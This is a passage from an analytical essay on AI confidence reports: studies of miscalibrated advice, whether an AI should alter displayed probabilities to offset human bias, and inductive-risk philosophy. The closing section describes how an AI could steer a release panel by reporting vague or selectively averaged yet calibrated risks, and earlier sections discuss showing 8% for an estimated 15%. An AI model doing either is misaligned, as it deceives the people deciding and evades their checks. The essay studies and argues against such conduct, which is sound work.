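| 80% | 70% | 7.2 points |

People with the overconfident AI followed wrong advice 41% of the time, compared with 28% for the calibrated AI. People with the underconfident AI rejected more of its correct advice. Only about a quarter of the people in these two groups recognised that their AI was miscalibrated. A 10-point error in confidence removed about 40% of the benefit. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success on long tasks by more than 10 points.

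In a second experiment with 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and showed them whether each answer in a practice phase was right. About three-quarters now recognised the miscalibration. Participants followed less of the overconfident AI's wrong advice, but they also trusted its answers less and rejected more of its correct advice, so their final accuracy was no better. They seem to have treated the miscalibration as a reason to distrust the AI altogether, when they could in principle have adjusted for it, for example by reading 80% confidence as 70%.

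A reader may also misunderstand what the confidence figure refers to. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight users of AI chatbots. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or as how closely it followed its source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Some switched between meanings during a single interview.

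Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment with 5,151 people in the United States. Each person saw one chatbot answer about caring for a plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were marked with high or low confidence, such as "85%" or "30%", and others showed sources or no indicator. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 on average and low-confidence answers at 3.62. This difference is much smaller than it would be if people had taken the confidence levels at face value. Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust.

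This experiment can't show whether confidence figures improve decisions, because the researchers attached high and low confidence to right and wrong answers alike, so participants had nothing to gain by following the figure. Each person also saw only one answer and had nothing at stake. But the experiment suggests that adding an unexplained percentage to a chatbot's answer will change most readers' opinions very little.

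### An experiment on the hand-over itself

None of these experiments tests the whole hand-over. The road-salting players used probabilities to decide, but the game set the costs. Virginia's judges used their own values, but nobody had asked them to state them beforehand. The fact-checkers had no reason to weigh one kind of mistake more heavily than the other.

A better test would first ask participants how bad a leak is compared with a needless delay. If someone says a leak is nine times as bad, the researcher would explain that this means delaying every version with a leak risk above 10%, then let her change her answer. Asking again a week later, in different words, would show how stable her answer is.

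The participants would then decide whether to release each of a series of old versions whose faults the researcher knows. They would be randomly assigned to four groups. The first would see only "release" or "delay" from an AI whose estimates have proved well calibrated. The second would see the AI's probability estimate, the third would see that estimate beside their own threshold, and the fourth would get no help. Everyone would also write down their own estimate of the risk before each decision.

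The researcher would score each decision by the participant's own weights. Suppose someone with a 10% threshold sees ten versions with a 5% risk and ten with a 15% risk. If she follows her threshold, her expected loss is 10 × 0.45 + 10 × 0.85 = 13. If she delays four of the safer versions and releases three of the riskier ones, each of these seven decisions adds 0.50, which raises her expected loss to 16.5. Someone with a 25% threshold should release all twenty, so the researcher wouldn't count any of those releases as a mistake.

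Her own risk estimates would help explain the departures. If she releases a version that the AI rates at 15% because she thinks the risk is 6%, she disagrees about a fact, and comparing both sets of estimates with the outcomes will show whether hers are better. If she agrees that the risk is 15% and still releases the version, she has either misapplied her weights or left something out of them. The researcher could ask whether she wants to change her decision or her weights, then use a new set of versions to see whether the revised weights match her decisions. The same method could distinguish a judge who thinks the score overstates a young person's risk from one who thinks prison is worse for the young.

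Stating weights first may make people stick to them just to look consistent, so another group should state theirs afterwards. Paying participants according to the outcome would replace their values with the researcher's, as the road-salting game does. So it would be better to recruit people who make such decisions at work and use real cases. Some of them may have no stable view of how bad a leak is, and for them a more accurate or clearer probability won't be enough to improve decisions.

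## Should the AI adjust its numbers to offset human misreading?

If people give an accurate 15% too much weight, an AI could show them a lower number that leads them to react as they should to 15%. Supporters of this idea care more about whether readers decide well than about whether the number is true.

### Advice that looks surer than it is

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tested altered confidence on four tasks. People judged which of two periods a painting came from, which of two American cities a photo showed, whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic, and which of two income levels a person had, given census details such as age and education. They marked their answer on a sliding scale from certainty in one option to certainty in the other, then saw the AI's answer on the same scale and could move their own. The "AI"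 answer was the average answer of an earlier group of people, and its confidence was roughly calibrated before it was altered.

The researchers collected answers from 246 people to learn how they respond to advice. About half the time, people didn't change their answer, so the researchers trained one small neural network to predict whether a person would change their answer and another to predict by how much. They then searched for the adjustment to the displayed confidence that would lead these simulated people to the best final answers.

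The change replaces the log-odds of the AI's confidence *c*, *L* = ln(*c*/(1 − *c*)), with α*L* + β. If α and β are both 1, the AI shows 60% confidence as 80% and never shows less than 73%. Its preferred answer stays the same. The search produced a large β, so even hesitant advice looked fairly confident.

New participants, 50 for each task, saw either the original confidence or the altered version. In the United States, the altered version improved final accuracy on nearly all the tasks. In Britain, where the researchers repeated two of the tasks, it raised accuracy by 8.5 points for the paintings and 1.7 points for the cities.

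The gains were largest where the advice was most accurate. The advice about paintings was right 90% of the time, while people without advice were right 64% of the time, so almost anything that made people follow it more would have helped. Exaggeration can do harm when the AI's advantage over people is smaller or its mistakes are harder to spot. In the city-photo experiment by Li and colleagues, an AI that overstated its confidence helped people less than a calibrated one. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their AI can mislead users and say the method isn't yet suitable for practical use.

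Whether the AI should exaggerate or understate its confidence also depends on the purpose of the adjustment. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices learned to judge whether images of white blood cells showed a sign of cancer, practising with an AI that was right about 94% of the time. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate system. Another saw well-calibrated probabilities, mostly close to 0% or 100%, and a third saw only yes-or-no answers. When they later judged cells without the AI, only those who had seen the overcautious probabilities were better calibrated than before. They had learned to be less sure in general, but not which cells were hard. So exaggerated confidence may help people follow good advice, but understated confidence may help them when they later have to judge without the AI.

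### Showing 8% for a risk of 15%

Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, put calibrated probabilities through the inverse of Tversky and Kahneman's formula for how people weigh probabilities. If people treat a reported 90% as 80%, the system reports 90% when the true chance is 80%. In one experiment, 150 people said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity because of a rain forecast. In another, 175 people decided on loans. Participants' choices correlated more strongly with the system's predictions when it used this correction than when it showed the calibrated numbers, but they didn't say they trusted it more.

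This shows that people followed the numbers more closely, but not that they decided better. The rain task had no right answer, because nobody had specified how bad it would be to get wet or to cancel.

For the release panel, the formula for losses gives a stated 15% a weight of about 22%. A stated 8% gets a weight of about 15%. In the formula, 0.08^0.69 is 0.175 and 0.92^0.69 is 0.944. Their sum, 1.119, raised to the power 1/0.69 is 1.177, and 0.175/1.177 is 0.149. To offset the overweighting, the AI would show a true 15% as about 8%.

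The correction works well for a panel that actually weighs risks this way. It raises the true risk above which the panel delays a version from about 4% to about 9.7%, close to the 10% its weights imply.

But a panel that takes the number at face value will release the version, because 8% is below its 10% threshold. The panel's expected loss is then 1.35 instead of 0.85. It will make the same mistake with every version whose true risk is between 10% and 17%.

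| True risk | Number shown | Best decision | Panel that overweights small risks | Panel that takes the number at face value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4% | Release | Releases | Releases |
| 15% | 8% | Delay | Delays | Releases |
| 30% | 26% | Delay | Delays | Delays |

The altered probabilities can also add up to more than 100%. The same formula turns an 85% chance that the version is sound into 95%, so the AI would show 8% for "faulty" and 95% for "sound". The correction also doesn't help a reader who mistakes the percentage for the share of records that will leak.

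The correction also assumes that the extra weight is a mistake, which economists dispute. If it is a preference, an AI that cancels it out overrules the people whose job is to set the values.

### Readers differ, and they learn

The right adjustment depends on how strongly the AI's readers overweight small risks. Nizri and colleagues used an exponent of 0.71 for everyone, taken from a survey of Americans, and they note that the right value varies with the person, the task and the culture. For a true risk of 15%, the AI would show 6.5% with an exponent of 0.61 and 10.5% with an exponent of 0.8. Those numbers fall on opposite sides of the panel's threshold, and a single panel could include both kinds of reader. The company's insurer might also put the 8% into a pricing formula, where no human overweighting would offset the adjustment, and underestimate the risk by almost half.

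Readers also adapt, just as someone who sets her clock five minutes fast soon learns to subtract the five minutes. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) studied this kind of adjustment with 200 people. In each of 50 rounds, an AI said which colour of moving dots was most common and how confident it was. People judged whether it was right and then immediately learned the answer. With an overconfident AI, they judged correctly 55% of the time in the first ten rounds and 87% in the last ten, when they did as well as people with a calibrated AI.

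Once a panel learns that 15% of the versions shown at 8% are faulty, it will read 8% as 15% and be as cautious as before. To keep offsetting this caution, the AI would have to show about 3%, until the panel learned to correct for that too. A real panel would learn more slowly than Li and Steyvers's participants, because it discovers some outcomes late and others never, but the delay would only let the altered numbers mislead newcomers and outsiders for longer.

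### A number that nobody can check

If an AI reports its true estimates and 15 of 100 versions rated 8% turn out to be faulty, something is probably wrong. If the AI reports 8% when its estimate is 15%, to offset the panel's misreading, the company should expect 15 faulty versions. To check the AI, the company needs to know the formula and convert 8% back to 15%. But if the panel also knows the formula, it can do the same, and the adjustment stops working.

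The company could give auditors the true numbers and show the panel only the altered ones. The panel, which is responsible for the decision, would then know less about the risk than the auditors who check the decision afterwards, and someone would have to keep the true estimate from the panel. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* rejects this kind of secrecy, even though its results favoured a miscalibrated display. It recommends that the model's calibrated probability remain available and that any altered signal be explicit and governed by rules.

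Letting an AI adjust its numbers to offset misreading also makes it harder to catch an AI that alters them for other reasons. Suppose the company discovers that its AI estimated a risk of 15% and showed 6%. The AI may have judged that this panel is unusually fearful, which is plausible because people vary so much. Or its developer may have trained it to get software released quickly. The displayed number would be the same in both cases. If the rule is that the AI must show its own estimate, showing 6% is a violation, and the company doesn't have to work out the AI's motive.

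### Is an altered number a lie?

An AI that estimates a 15% risk but tells the panel "8%" contradicts its own calculations. Defenders of adjustment reply that no way of presenting a risk is neutral. The clinicians deciding whether to discharge Mr. Jones reacted differently to "20 out of 100" and "20%", and somebody has to choose between the two. Vodrahalli and colleagues suggest thinking of altered confidence as a nudge. They argue that a user may not fully grasp what a confidence of 0.7 means, so a different number may convey it better.

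Defenders of adjustment are right that every format influences people, but that doesn't make a false number as acceptable as a true one. "20 out of 100" and "20%" are both true, and a reader can convert one into the other or ask for both. But if the AI reports 8% when its estimate is 15%, she can't recover the 15% unless someone tells her how the AI altered it. The influence of format is a reason to choose formats carefully, and perhaps to settle on one before anybody knows the result.

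Adjusting for misreading is easier to justify with words than with numbers. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) proposes judging a language model's prose by whether readers can make calibrated forecasts from it. If a panel takes "unlikely" to mean 30%, an AI that means 15% should choose another word. That isn't deceptive, because "unlikely" has no exact meaning for the AI to misstate.

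An AI could avoid deception by labelling the number, for instance "8%, adjusted for readers who overweight small risks". But a panel member who reads this can reasonably ask for the unadjusted figure, 15%, and once she has it, she no longer needs the 8%.

### Fitting a true number to its reader

An AI can adapt a probability to the reader without falsifying it. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez pointed out in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) that even a rational reader may be unable to make the best use of calibrated confidence when she knows things the AI doesn't.

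Suppose an engineer worries about a quarter of the versions that the AI rates at 10% risk. Those versions have a 28% risk and the rest have a 4% risk, so the average is 10% and the AI is calibrated. She also worries about every version the AI rates at 20%, and their risk is 20%. If the threshold for delaying a release is 25%, she should delay the versions rated 10% that worry her and release all those rated 20%. This rule would be hard to guess from the AI's numbers, because it means being more cautious when the AI reports a lower risk.

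The remedy is to ask the engineer for her view before showing her a number, and to calibrate the AI's probabilities separately for the cases that worry her and the cases that don't. The AI then reports 28%, 4% or 20%. Each number is the true frequency for cases like the one she is judging, so the company can still check it against outcomes.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested such an adjustment in a study with 703 people. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black, and could revise their guess after seeing the AI's probability. Recalibrating the AI against the players' own confidence raised the share of best guesses slightly, by about 2 percentage points, without making any of the AI's numbers false.

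### Correcting the decision instead of the number

The company can also keep the 15% as it is and change how the panel uses it. The panel agrees on its weights before anyone sees a report. A short program calculates the threshold from those weights and prints "15%, above your threshold of 10%", along with the expected loss from each choice. The panel members then don't have to judge by feel how much a 15% risk should count, which is the step where they overweight it.

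*Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) is the closest test of this approach. In the study, 150 loan specialists reviewed applications and were paid for each correct decision. Both kinds of mistake counted equally, so the right threshold was 50%. Specialists who saw only whether the AI's score was above 50% were 4 percentage points more accurate and about 7% faster than those who saw the score itself. Cut-offs of 30% and 70% worked less well, so the benefit depended on the right threshold and not just on a simpler message.

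The message "above 50%" is true, but it hides how far above, and it suits only people with that threshold. The specialists also knew nothing relevant that the AI didn't, so they lost little by deferring to it. Dreyfuss and Hoong mention that Agarwal and colleagues found no benefit from simplified scores in a fact-checking task. Showing the panel both the 15% and the comparison would hide nothing, but neither experiment shows whether this works as well as the comparison alone.

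The weights can also depend on how the company asks for them. If it asks the panel members how many needless delays would be as bad as one leak, they may say nine. If it asks what risk of a leak would make them delay, they may say 4%, because that question can lead to the overweighting the company is trying to avoid. A threshold of 4% implies that a leak is as bad as 24 needless delays. When the two answers disagree, the panel should discuss which one it stands by before the AI reports anything.

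Training alone is a weaker remedy. According to Dreyfuss and Hoong's review of past research, training people out of biases mostly fails unless it is very extensive, and any improvement tends to stay within the subject of the training. Practice on the company's own software is more promising, since Li and Steyvers's participants learned to interpret an AI's confidence in a session that typically took nine minutes. The company could run a similar session with old versions of its software, showing the true estimate for each version and then whether it was faulty.

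Members should be free to release a version that the program marks for delay, but they should record whether they doubt the AI's 15% estimate or have changed their minds about the 9 used to set the threshold. The company will then know whether to check the AI or update the threshold.

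## Does reporting probabilities leave every value judgement to the human?

If an AI reports its true estimate of 15%, and the panel compares it with a threshold based on the panel's own weights, the AI seems to have made no value judgement. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether an adviser can avoid making value judgements. The dispute concerns inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim, with the consequences that follow.

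### How sure is sure enough?

The best-known argument that advisers can't avoid value judgements is in Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Rudner says that part of a scientist's job is to accept some hypotheses and reject others. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so the scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical question.

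We should want more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner also asked how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they didn't insist on being surer.

Rudner set aside two better-known arguments, that scientists' values affect which problems they study and that scientists have personal biases. His opponents could reply that choosing a problem comes before the science, and that a perfect scientist would have no biases. He wanted an argument that applied even to the perfect scientist. It would also apply to an AI whose developers had removed every bias.

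An AI that reports only "sound" or "faulty" would need to be at least 90% sure before reporting "sound" to the first panel, 75% sure for the panel with the urgent security fix and 99% sure for the hospital, so no single threshold suits all three.

### Jeffrey's reply: accept nothing

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, drew a different conclusion from the same difficulty. He argued that if nobody can accept a hypothesis without judging how bad a mistake would be, scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses. They should state how probable each one is and let other people decide what to do.

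Richard Jeffrey's example is a batch of polio vaccine. A physician wants to know whether to give it to a child, and a veterinarian whether to give it to a monkey. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that the batch contains live virus, and that both rate the harm of throwing away a good batch at 1. The physician rates infecting a child at 10,000, so she should throw the batch away if the chance of live virus is above about 0.01%. The veterinarian rates infecting a monkey at 100, so his threshold is about 1% and he should use the batch. If a scientist declares the batch safe, she gives the physician the wrong advice, and if she declares it unsafe, she gives the veterinarian the wrong advice. Applying the strictest standard to everyone would give the wrong advice to people with less at stake. If she reports the 0.1% chance instead, both can make the right decision.

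Jeffrey also denied that people have to accept a hypothesis before acting on it. Suppose a skater thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break, and she would dislike a soaking as much as she would enjoy skating. She should skate, even though she hasn't concluded that the ice is safe.

This is essentially the division of labour proposed for the AI and the panel. Jeffrey didn't consider it fully satisfactory, because it needs a theory of how evidence determines a probability and would be hard to apply. It is also quite unlike ordinary science, since textbooks print Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electricity and magnetism, without giving their probabilities.

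### Is "15%" a claim that the AI has to accept?

Rudner anticipated the proposal that scientists should only state probabilities. He argued that a scientist who determines that a probability is 15% accepts the hypothesis that it is 15%. If accepting a hypothesis always requires a value judgement, an AI makes one whenever it reports a probability.

Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than they should accept other hypotheses. An AI can have an estimate of 15% without concluding that 15% is the correct estimate, just as someone can be fairly sure of a friend's birthday without a firm opinion about how sure she is. Jeffrey still considered Rudner's objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He conceded that such difficulties might defeat his view, but said they couldn't support the idea that scientists accept hypotheses.

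His reply applies better to having an estimate than to reporting one. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, point out that an analyst can choose how cautious to be, how many sources of error to consider, and how precisely to state a probability. Suppose the AI's tests put the risk at 9% but didn't cover the login system, and allowing for that gap would raise the estimate to 12%. The first panel would release the version at 9% and delay it at 12%, so its decision would depend on whether the AI made that allowance.

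A defender of Jeffrey could answer that the AI should include the allowance if that makes its estimates more accurate, whatever the panel thinks of leaks. The Brier score supports this, since an AI gets the best expected score by reporting the probabilities it believes. I think Rudner's objection has little force against an AI that uses all its evidence perfectly.

But real AIs make errors, and the score that developers use in training affects which errors training reduces first. The logarithmic score also rewards honest reports. Its penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the AI gave to what happened.

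| Error | Added to the expected Brier score | Added to the expected logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting 0.2% when the risk is 2% | 0.0003 | 0.028 |
| Reporting 40% when the risk is 30% | 0.0100 | 0.022 |

Under the Brier score, reporting 40% for a 30% risk is about 31 times as bad as reporting 0.2% for a 2% risk. Under the logarithmic score, it is slightly less bad than reporting 0.2%. Reporting 0.2% would make the hospital release a version that it should delay, while reporting 40% wouldn't change the hospital's decision or either panel's. Developers who train an AI on the Brier score may therefore be neglecting users like the hospital without realising it.

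### An AI at 10.5% that must say "low" or "medium"

An adviser who has an exact probability may not be free to report it. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, uses this point to revive Rudner's conclusion that scientists make value judgements as part of their work. Advisers often have to translate their beliefs into a prescribed scale that is coarser than those beliefs, such as the IPCC's list of terms. When a belief falls between two categories, the adviser has to choose one, and the better choice depends on which error would do more harm.

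Suppose the company's form offers only "low" (about 5%) and "medium" (about 20%), and the AI's estimate is 10.5%. The first panel will release the version if the AI reports "low" and delay it if the AI reports "medium".

Choosing the nearest category still requires choosing how to measure nearness. The estimate of 10.5% is 5.5 points above 5% ("low") and 9.5 points below 20% ("medium"), so it is nearer to "low" by subtraction. By ratio it is nearer to "medium", because 10.5% is 2.1 times 5%, while 20% is only 1.9 times 10.5%.

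Each rule also implies a set of weights. The subtraction rule switches from "low" to "medium" at 12.5%, which is the right threshold for a panel that considers a leak seven times as bad as a needless delay. The ratio rule switches at 10%, which is right for a panel that considers a leak nine times as bad. An AI that follows either rule favours one panel over the other, even if nobody meant it to.

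If the form sets the upper limit of "low" at exactly 10%, whoever wrote it has made the choice, leaving the AI nothing to choose. This is an improvement because the panel can see the limit and object to it.

Reporting finer numbers quickly reduces the damage, because the expected loss a wrong decision adds is proportional to the distance between the true risk and the threshold. It is ten times that distance for the first panel and a hundred times for the hospital, with its weights of 99 and 1. When the AI rounds to the nearest 5%, it reports risks between 1% and 2.5% as 0%, so the hospital wrongly releases those versions, but their true risk is at most 1.5 percentage points above its threshold.

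| AI rounds to the nearest | Most that rounding can add to the first panel's loss | Most that it can add to the hospital's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 0.1% | 0.005 | 0.05 |

An AI can write "10.5%" as easily as "low", so Steele's argument about coarse scales has little force if the AI is allowed to report its number. The argument is much stronger when an interface accepts only "low", "medium" and "high", or when the AI reports only multiples of 5%.

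Extra decimal places don't make an estimate more accurate. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) warns against presenting a model's high stated confidence as a calibrated probability unless someone has validated it for the task and setting. An estimate of 10.5% may be exactly what the AI calculated and still be several points off. The AI should keep the decimal, so that rounding adds no further error, and say how accurate its past estimates have been.

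Steele also defends Rudner's claim that stating a probability is already a value judgement, by appealing to the difference between private and public decisions. Part of that difference is that an adviser chooses which number to publish, and other people act on it, whereas people don't usually choose how sure they are.

### The case for value-free reports

Dressel (2022), in *Inductive risk*, describes two good reasons to want findings that don't depend on the adviser's values. If an adviser's values shape her findings, she restricts other people's choices without their consent, and she may end up believing what she would like to be true.

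Dressel tests Rudner's argument on an imaginary ideal scientist who knows all the available evidence and reasons without bias. The scientist has to decide whether to accept a result, so there are four possible outcomes. She may accept it when it is true (truth) or false (error), or turn it down when it is true (missed truth) or false (averted error). If each name stands for how good that outcome is, she should accept the result when its probability exceeds

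*t* = (averted error − error) / [(averted error − error) + (truth − missed truth)].

For the claim that a version is sound, the first panel assigns −9 to an error, −1 to a missed truth and 0 to the other two outcomes. This gives *t* = 9/(9 + 1) = 90%, which is the same as delaying whenever the risk exceeds 10%.

Dressel then separates the scientific value of each outcome, such as opening a new line of research, from its value to the rest of society. The scientist gives scientific value a weight between 0 and 1, and social value gets the remainder. Since she can set the weight at 1, Dressel concludes that even an ideal scientist who accepts and rejects hypotheses doesn't have to use social values.

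Setting the weight at 1 also looks like a value judgement. Dressel replies that this weight implies only that scientists may ignore the social consequences of their choices, not that they may aim to cause them. A funding agency, for instance, may ignore what a rejection does to an applicant's career. But he also thinks an ideal scientist should sometimes take social values into account and can do so without imposing them on anyone.

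I find his reply more convincing for the probability than for the testing behind it. An AI can ignore the consequences of a leak when it converts test results into a probability. But it also has to decide how many tests to run, and a hospital's records need more testing than the high scores in a free game. If the AI ignores the stakes, it will run too few tests for the hospital or too many for the game.

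Uygun Tunc and Tunc (2025), in *Inductive Risks and Evidential Thresholds*, defend value-freedom on other grounds. Critics say that any threshold for accepting a claim is arbitrary if it rests on scientific standards alone. Uygun Tunc and Tunc reply that social values have the same problem, and that using them makes the science worse. They would judge a method by its long-run reliability across many researchers, and treat value-freedom as an ideal. This is close to judging an AI by its record on many versions instead of asking whether each 15% estimate was right.

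Brian MacGillivray, whose 2019 article Hicks and colleagues criticise, thinks risk analysts can largely replace personal judgement with formal methods. They can run several models, check how much the answer depends on each assumption, and put the result into a decision analysis that states the values openly. Hicks and colleagues reply that somebody still has to decide which models to run and how many. MacGillivray also objects that nobody elected scientists to judge which social consequences are worse. Hicks and colleagues agree that scientists shouldn't impose their personal values, but say the values could come from the public or its representatives.

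An adviser can more easily adapt standards of evidence to a client's values when there is only one client. The philosopher Stephen John argues that scientists who address the public can't do this for everyone who might rely on them, so they shouldn't base their standards on their audiences' differing values. He recommends a fixed, high standard of evidence for public claims, so that people with very different values can trust them.

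A fixed, high standard looks like the strictest-standard rule that Jeffrey rejected. The two proposals are easier to reconcile if we treat John's as a rule about what to state outright. A public report could call a version "safe" only when its risk is below 1%, and the hospital could rely on that label. The first panel would also want to know which of the other versions have a 5% risk and which have 15%. An AI that reported only the safe versions would not give the panel this information.

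### When should an AI answer "unknown"?

An AI that isn't sure of the risk might answer "unknown" to avoid misleading anyone, but refusing to answer also has consequences. Hicks and colleagues describe a tension in any report between telling people true things, which favors saying more, and avoiding error, which favors saying less. They include the consequences of not reporting something true among those an analyst has to consider.

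Suppose the AI can answer "sound", "faulty" or "unknown", and "unknown" leads to a thorough check by an engineer, which finds the truth at a loss of 0.45. The AI's answer determines what the first panel does. If the risk is *q*, the expected loss is 9*q* for answering "sound" and 1 − *q* for answering "faulty". "Unknown" is the best answer when both exceed 0.45, that is, when the risk is between 5% and 55%.

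For the panel with the urgent security fix, a needless delay has a weight of 3, so the range is 5% to 85%. If the check had a weight of 0.90, the first panel's range would shrink to a single point, 10%. When an AI should say "unknown" therefore depends on the weights given to a leak, a needless delay and the check. An AI that says "unknown" whenever its confidence is below some fixed figure has built-in weights that the panel didn't choose.

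Whether the seemingly modest answer "unknown" is cautious or reckless also depends on what the company does next. If the company releases every version the AI doesn't warn about, answering "unknown" at a risk of 15% leads to an expected loss of 1.35. If it delays every version the AI can't clear, the same answer leads to an expected loss of 0.85.

An AI that can report numbers rarely needs to say "unknown". It can report "about 15%, based on past releases, because I couldn't run the tests", and the panel can then decide whether to have the tests run. The exception is when a number has so little evidence behind it that people would be better off without it, for instance because they would treat a guess as a measurement. Deciding when to withhold a number means weighing the harm of misleading people against the harm of telling them nothing, so the AI's makers should let the panel set the rule.

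### What the AI decides before there is a number

Even an exact, unrounded probability answers a question that someone had to choose. *The Epistemic Risk in Representation* (Harvard and Winsberg, 2022) says that philosophers have paid too little attention to such choices. For example, researchers may compare the drug adalimumab with methotrexate or with sulfasalazine. Neither comparison is false, but a trial of one doesn't tell patients how adalimumab compares with the other drug. Harvard and Winsberg say that people should judge such choices by whether they suit the purpose, and that the purpose depends on values.

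By 2026 some philosophers were using a similar point directly against Jeffrey. In a large environmental assessment, scientists help decide which policies, possible states of the world and outcomes to consider, and they may help put numbers on how good the outcomes are. If so, reporting only probabilities doesn't leave the values to the policymakers, because the scientists have already shaped the choice the probabilities apply to.

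In the release example, the panel is choosing between releasing the version and delaying it. Suppose it could also release the version to a tenth of the customers first. The panel rates the loss from this option at 0.9 if the version is faulty, since a tenth as many people are at risk, and at 0.5 if it is sound, since most customers have to wait. At a risk of 15%, the expected loss is 0.135 + 0.425 = 0.56, compared with 0.85 for a delay. If nobody mentions this option, the panel will choose the delay, even though the AI's 15% is accurate and the panel applied its weights correctly.

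The AI may also leave out an outcome. Suppose the version has a 5% chance of exposing records and a 20% chance of locking customers out of their accounts for a day. If the AI reports only the 5%, the panel can't weigh the lockout. The report would contain no false statement and would pass any calibration test.

Elabbar (2023) compares scientific advisers with museum curators, who decide what visitors see. He doubts that respect for the decision-maker's autonomy can settle every choice about what to present, and proposes fairness in distributing knowledge as a guide instead. An AI with limited time might then consider whose questions have gone unanswered, perhaps the customers whose records are at risk.

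Winsberg (2024), in *Managing Values in Science*, doubts that people can separate facts from values in practice at all, even though the two are different. Suppose you ask him whether you can cross the road before a truck arrives. To say yes or no, he has to estimate when the truck will arrive and weigh your being hit against your getting across. Even he may find it hard to say how much the estimate and the weighing each contributed to his answer. He concludes that scientists and the public can't simply give each other a list of the values that went into a piece of research, or that ought to go into it.

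This objection is strong against handing over every value in a complex model, but weaker against the release panel's arrangement. The truck expert could report a 2% chance of being hit, and the person crossing could decide whether that is too high. Many smaller judgements went into the 2%, as Winsberg would point out, but most of them may not matter. A person whose threshold is 10% doesn't need to know about them if the estimate stays between 1% and 3% under every reasonable set of assumptions, but she does if it ranges from 1% to 20%.

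### From human advisers to AI

An AI that must choose a category, round a number or decide when to say "unknown" faces the same choices as a human adviser, with the same consequences. Both must also decide what to examine first, because there is always more to check than there is time for.

Jeffrey saw two ways to resolve the conflict between the physician and the veterinarian. The scientist could give both the same probability, or she could judge the hypothesis separately for each of their decisions. Few scientists have time to make separate judgements for everyone who uses their work, but an AI could report 0.1% to thousands of people and compare it with each person's own threshold. It could also repeat its analysis under different assumptions, which human advisers usually don't have time to do, and show the panel which assumptions would change the decision.

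The same reach makes an AI's built-in choices more serious. A colleague may notice if one human adviser forgets that a version can lock customers out, but if thousands of companies rely on the same AI and its developers omitted lockouts from its standard report, all of them may overlook the risk at once. The companies would still set their own weights for leaks and delays, but none of them would have chosen to ignore lockouts.

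## Can an AI steer the decision with calibrated reports?

An AI might favour one decision over another, for example because its developer trained it on the ratings of customers who like quick releases. If it understated the risks, the company would eventually find out from its records, because more versions would prove faulty than the AI had predicted. But the AI can push the panel towards releasing without ever failing a calibration check.

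Suppose half the company's versions have a 4% risk of being faulty, half have a 14% risk, and the AI can tell which are which. The panel's threshold for delaying a release is 10%. If the AI reports 4% and 14%, the panel releases the safer half and delays the riskier half. If it reports 9% for every version, the panel releases them all. The 9% reports are still perfectly calibrated, because 9% of the versions are faulty.

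| True risk | Expected loss if the AI reports the true risk | Expected loss if the AI reports 9% |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.36 (released) | 0.36 (released) |
| 14% | 0.86 (delayed) | 1.26 (released) |
| Average | 0.61 | 0.81 |

The vague report adds 0.40 to the expected loss for each of the riskier versions. The panel used the number correctly, because at a 9% risk releasing has a lower expected loss (0.81) than delaying (0.91). But the panel does no better than it would with no AI, knowing only that 9% of past versions were faulty.

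### What a calibration check allows

Jain and Perchet (2024), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, worked out how far a forecaster can steer a decision with calibrated forecasts. In their model, a listener compares past forecasts with what happened. The listener takes the forecasts at face value as long as they pass this check, and the forecaster faces a heavy penalty whenever the forecasts fail it.

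In their example, each day's weather matches the previous day's 80% of the time, so an honest forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. Over ten sample days, these forecasts pass the calibration test, with rain on four of the five days given 80% and one of the five given 20%. Forecasts of 60% and 40% for the same ten days also pass, with rain on three of the five days given 60% and two of the five given 40%. In the long run, a 60% forecast is accurate if the forecaster gives it on two 80% days for every 20% day. Forecasts of 100% and 0% fail the test.

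In general, the forecasts that pass are the ones a forecaster can make by averaging truthful forecasts together, in any proportions. A forecaster can therefore be vaguer than its knowledge allows, but not more precise. The AI couldn't keep reporting 2%, because no group of versions has a risk that low. (The result describes the long run, and assumes that the process generating the outcomes doesn't drift.)

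The AI can also choose which cases to average. Suppose the riskier half of the versions had a 20% risk instead of 14%. If the AI reported the overall average of 12% for every version, the panel would delay them all. But out of 100 versions, the AI could group 29 of the 50 risky ones with the 50 safe ones and report their average risk, 9.9%. It would truthfully report 20% for the other 21. The panel would then release 79 versions, compared with 50 if the AI had reported candidly.

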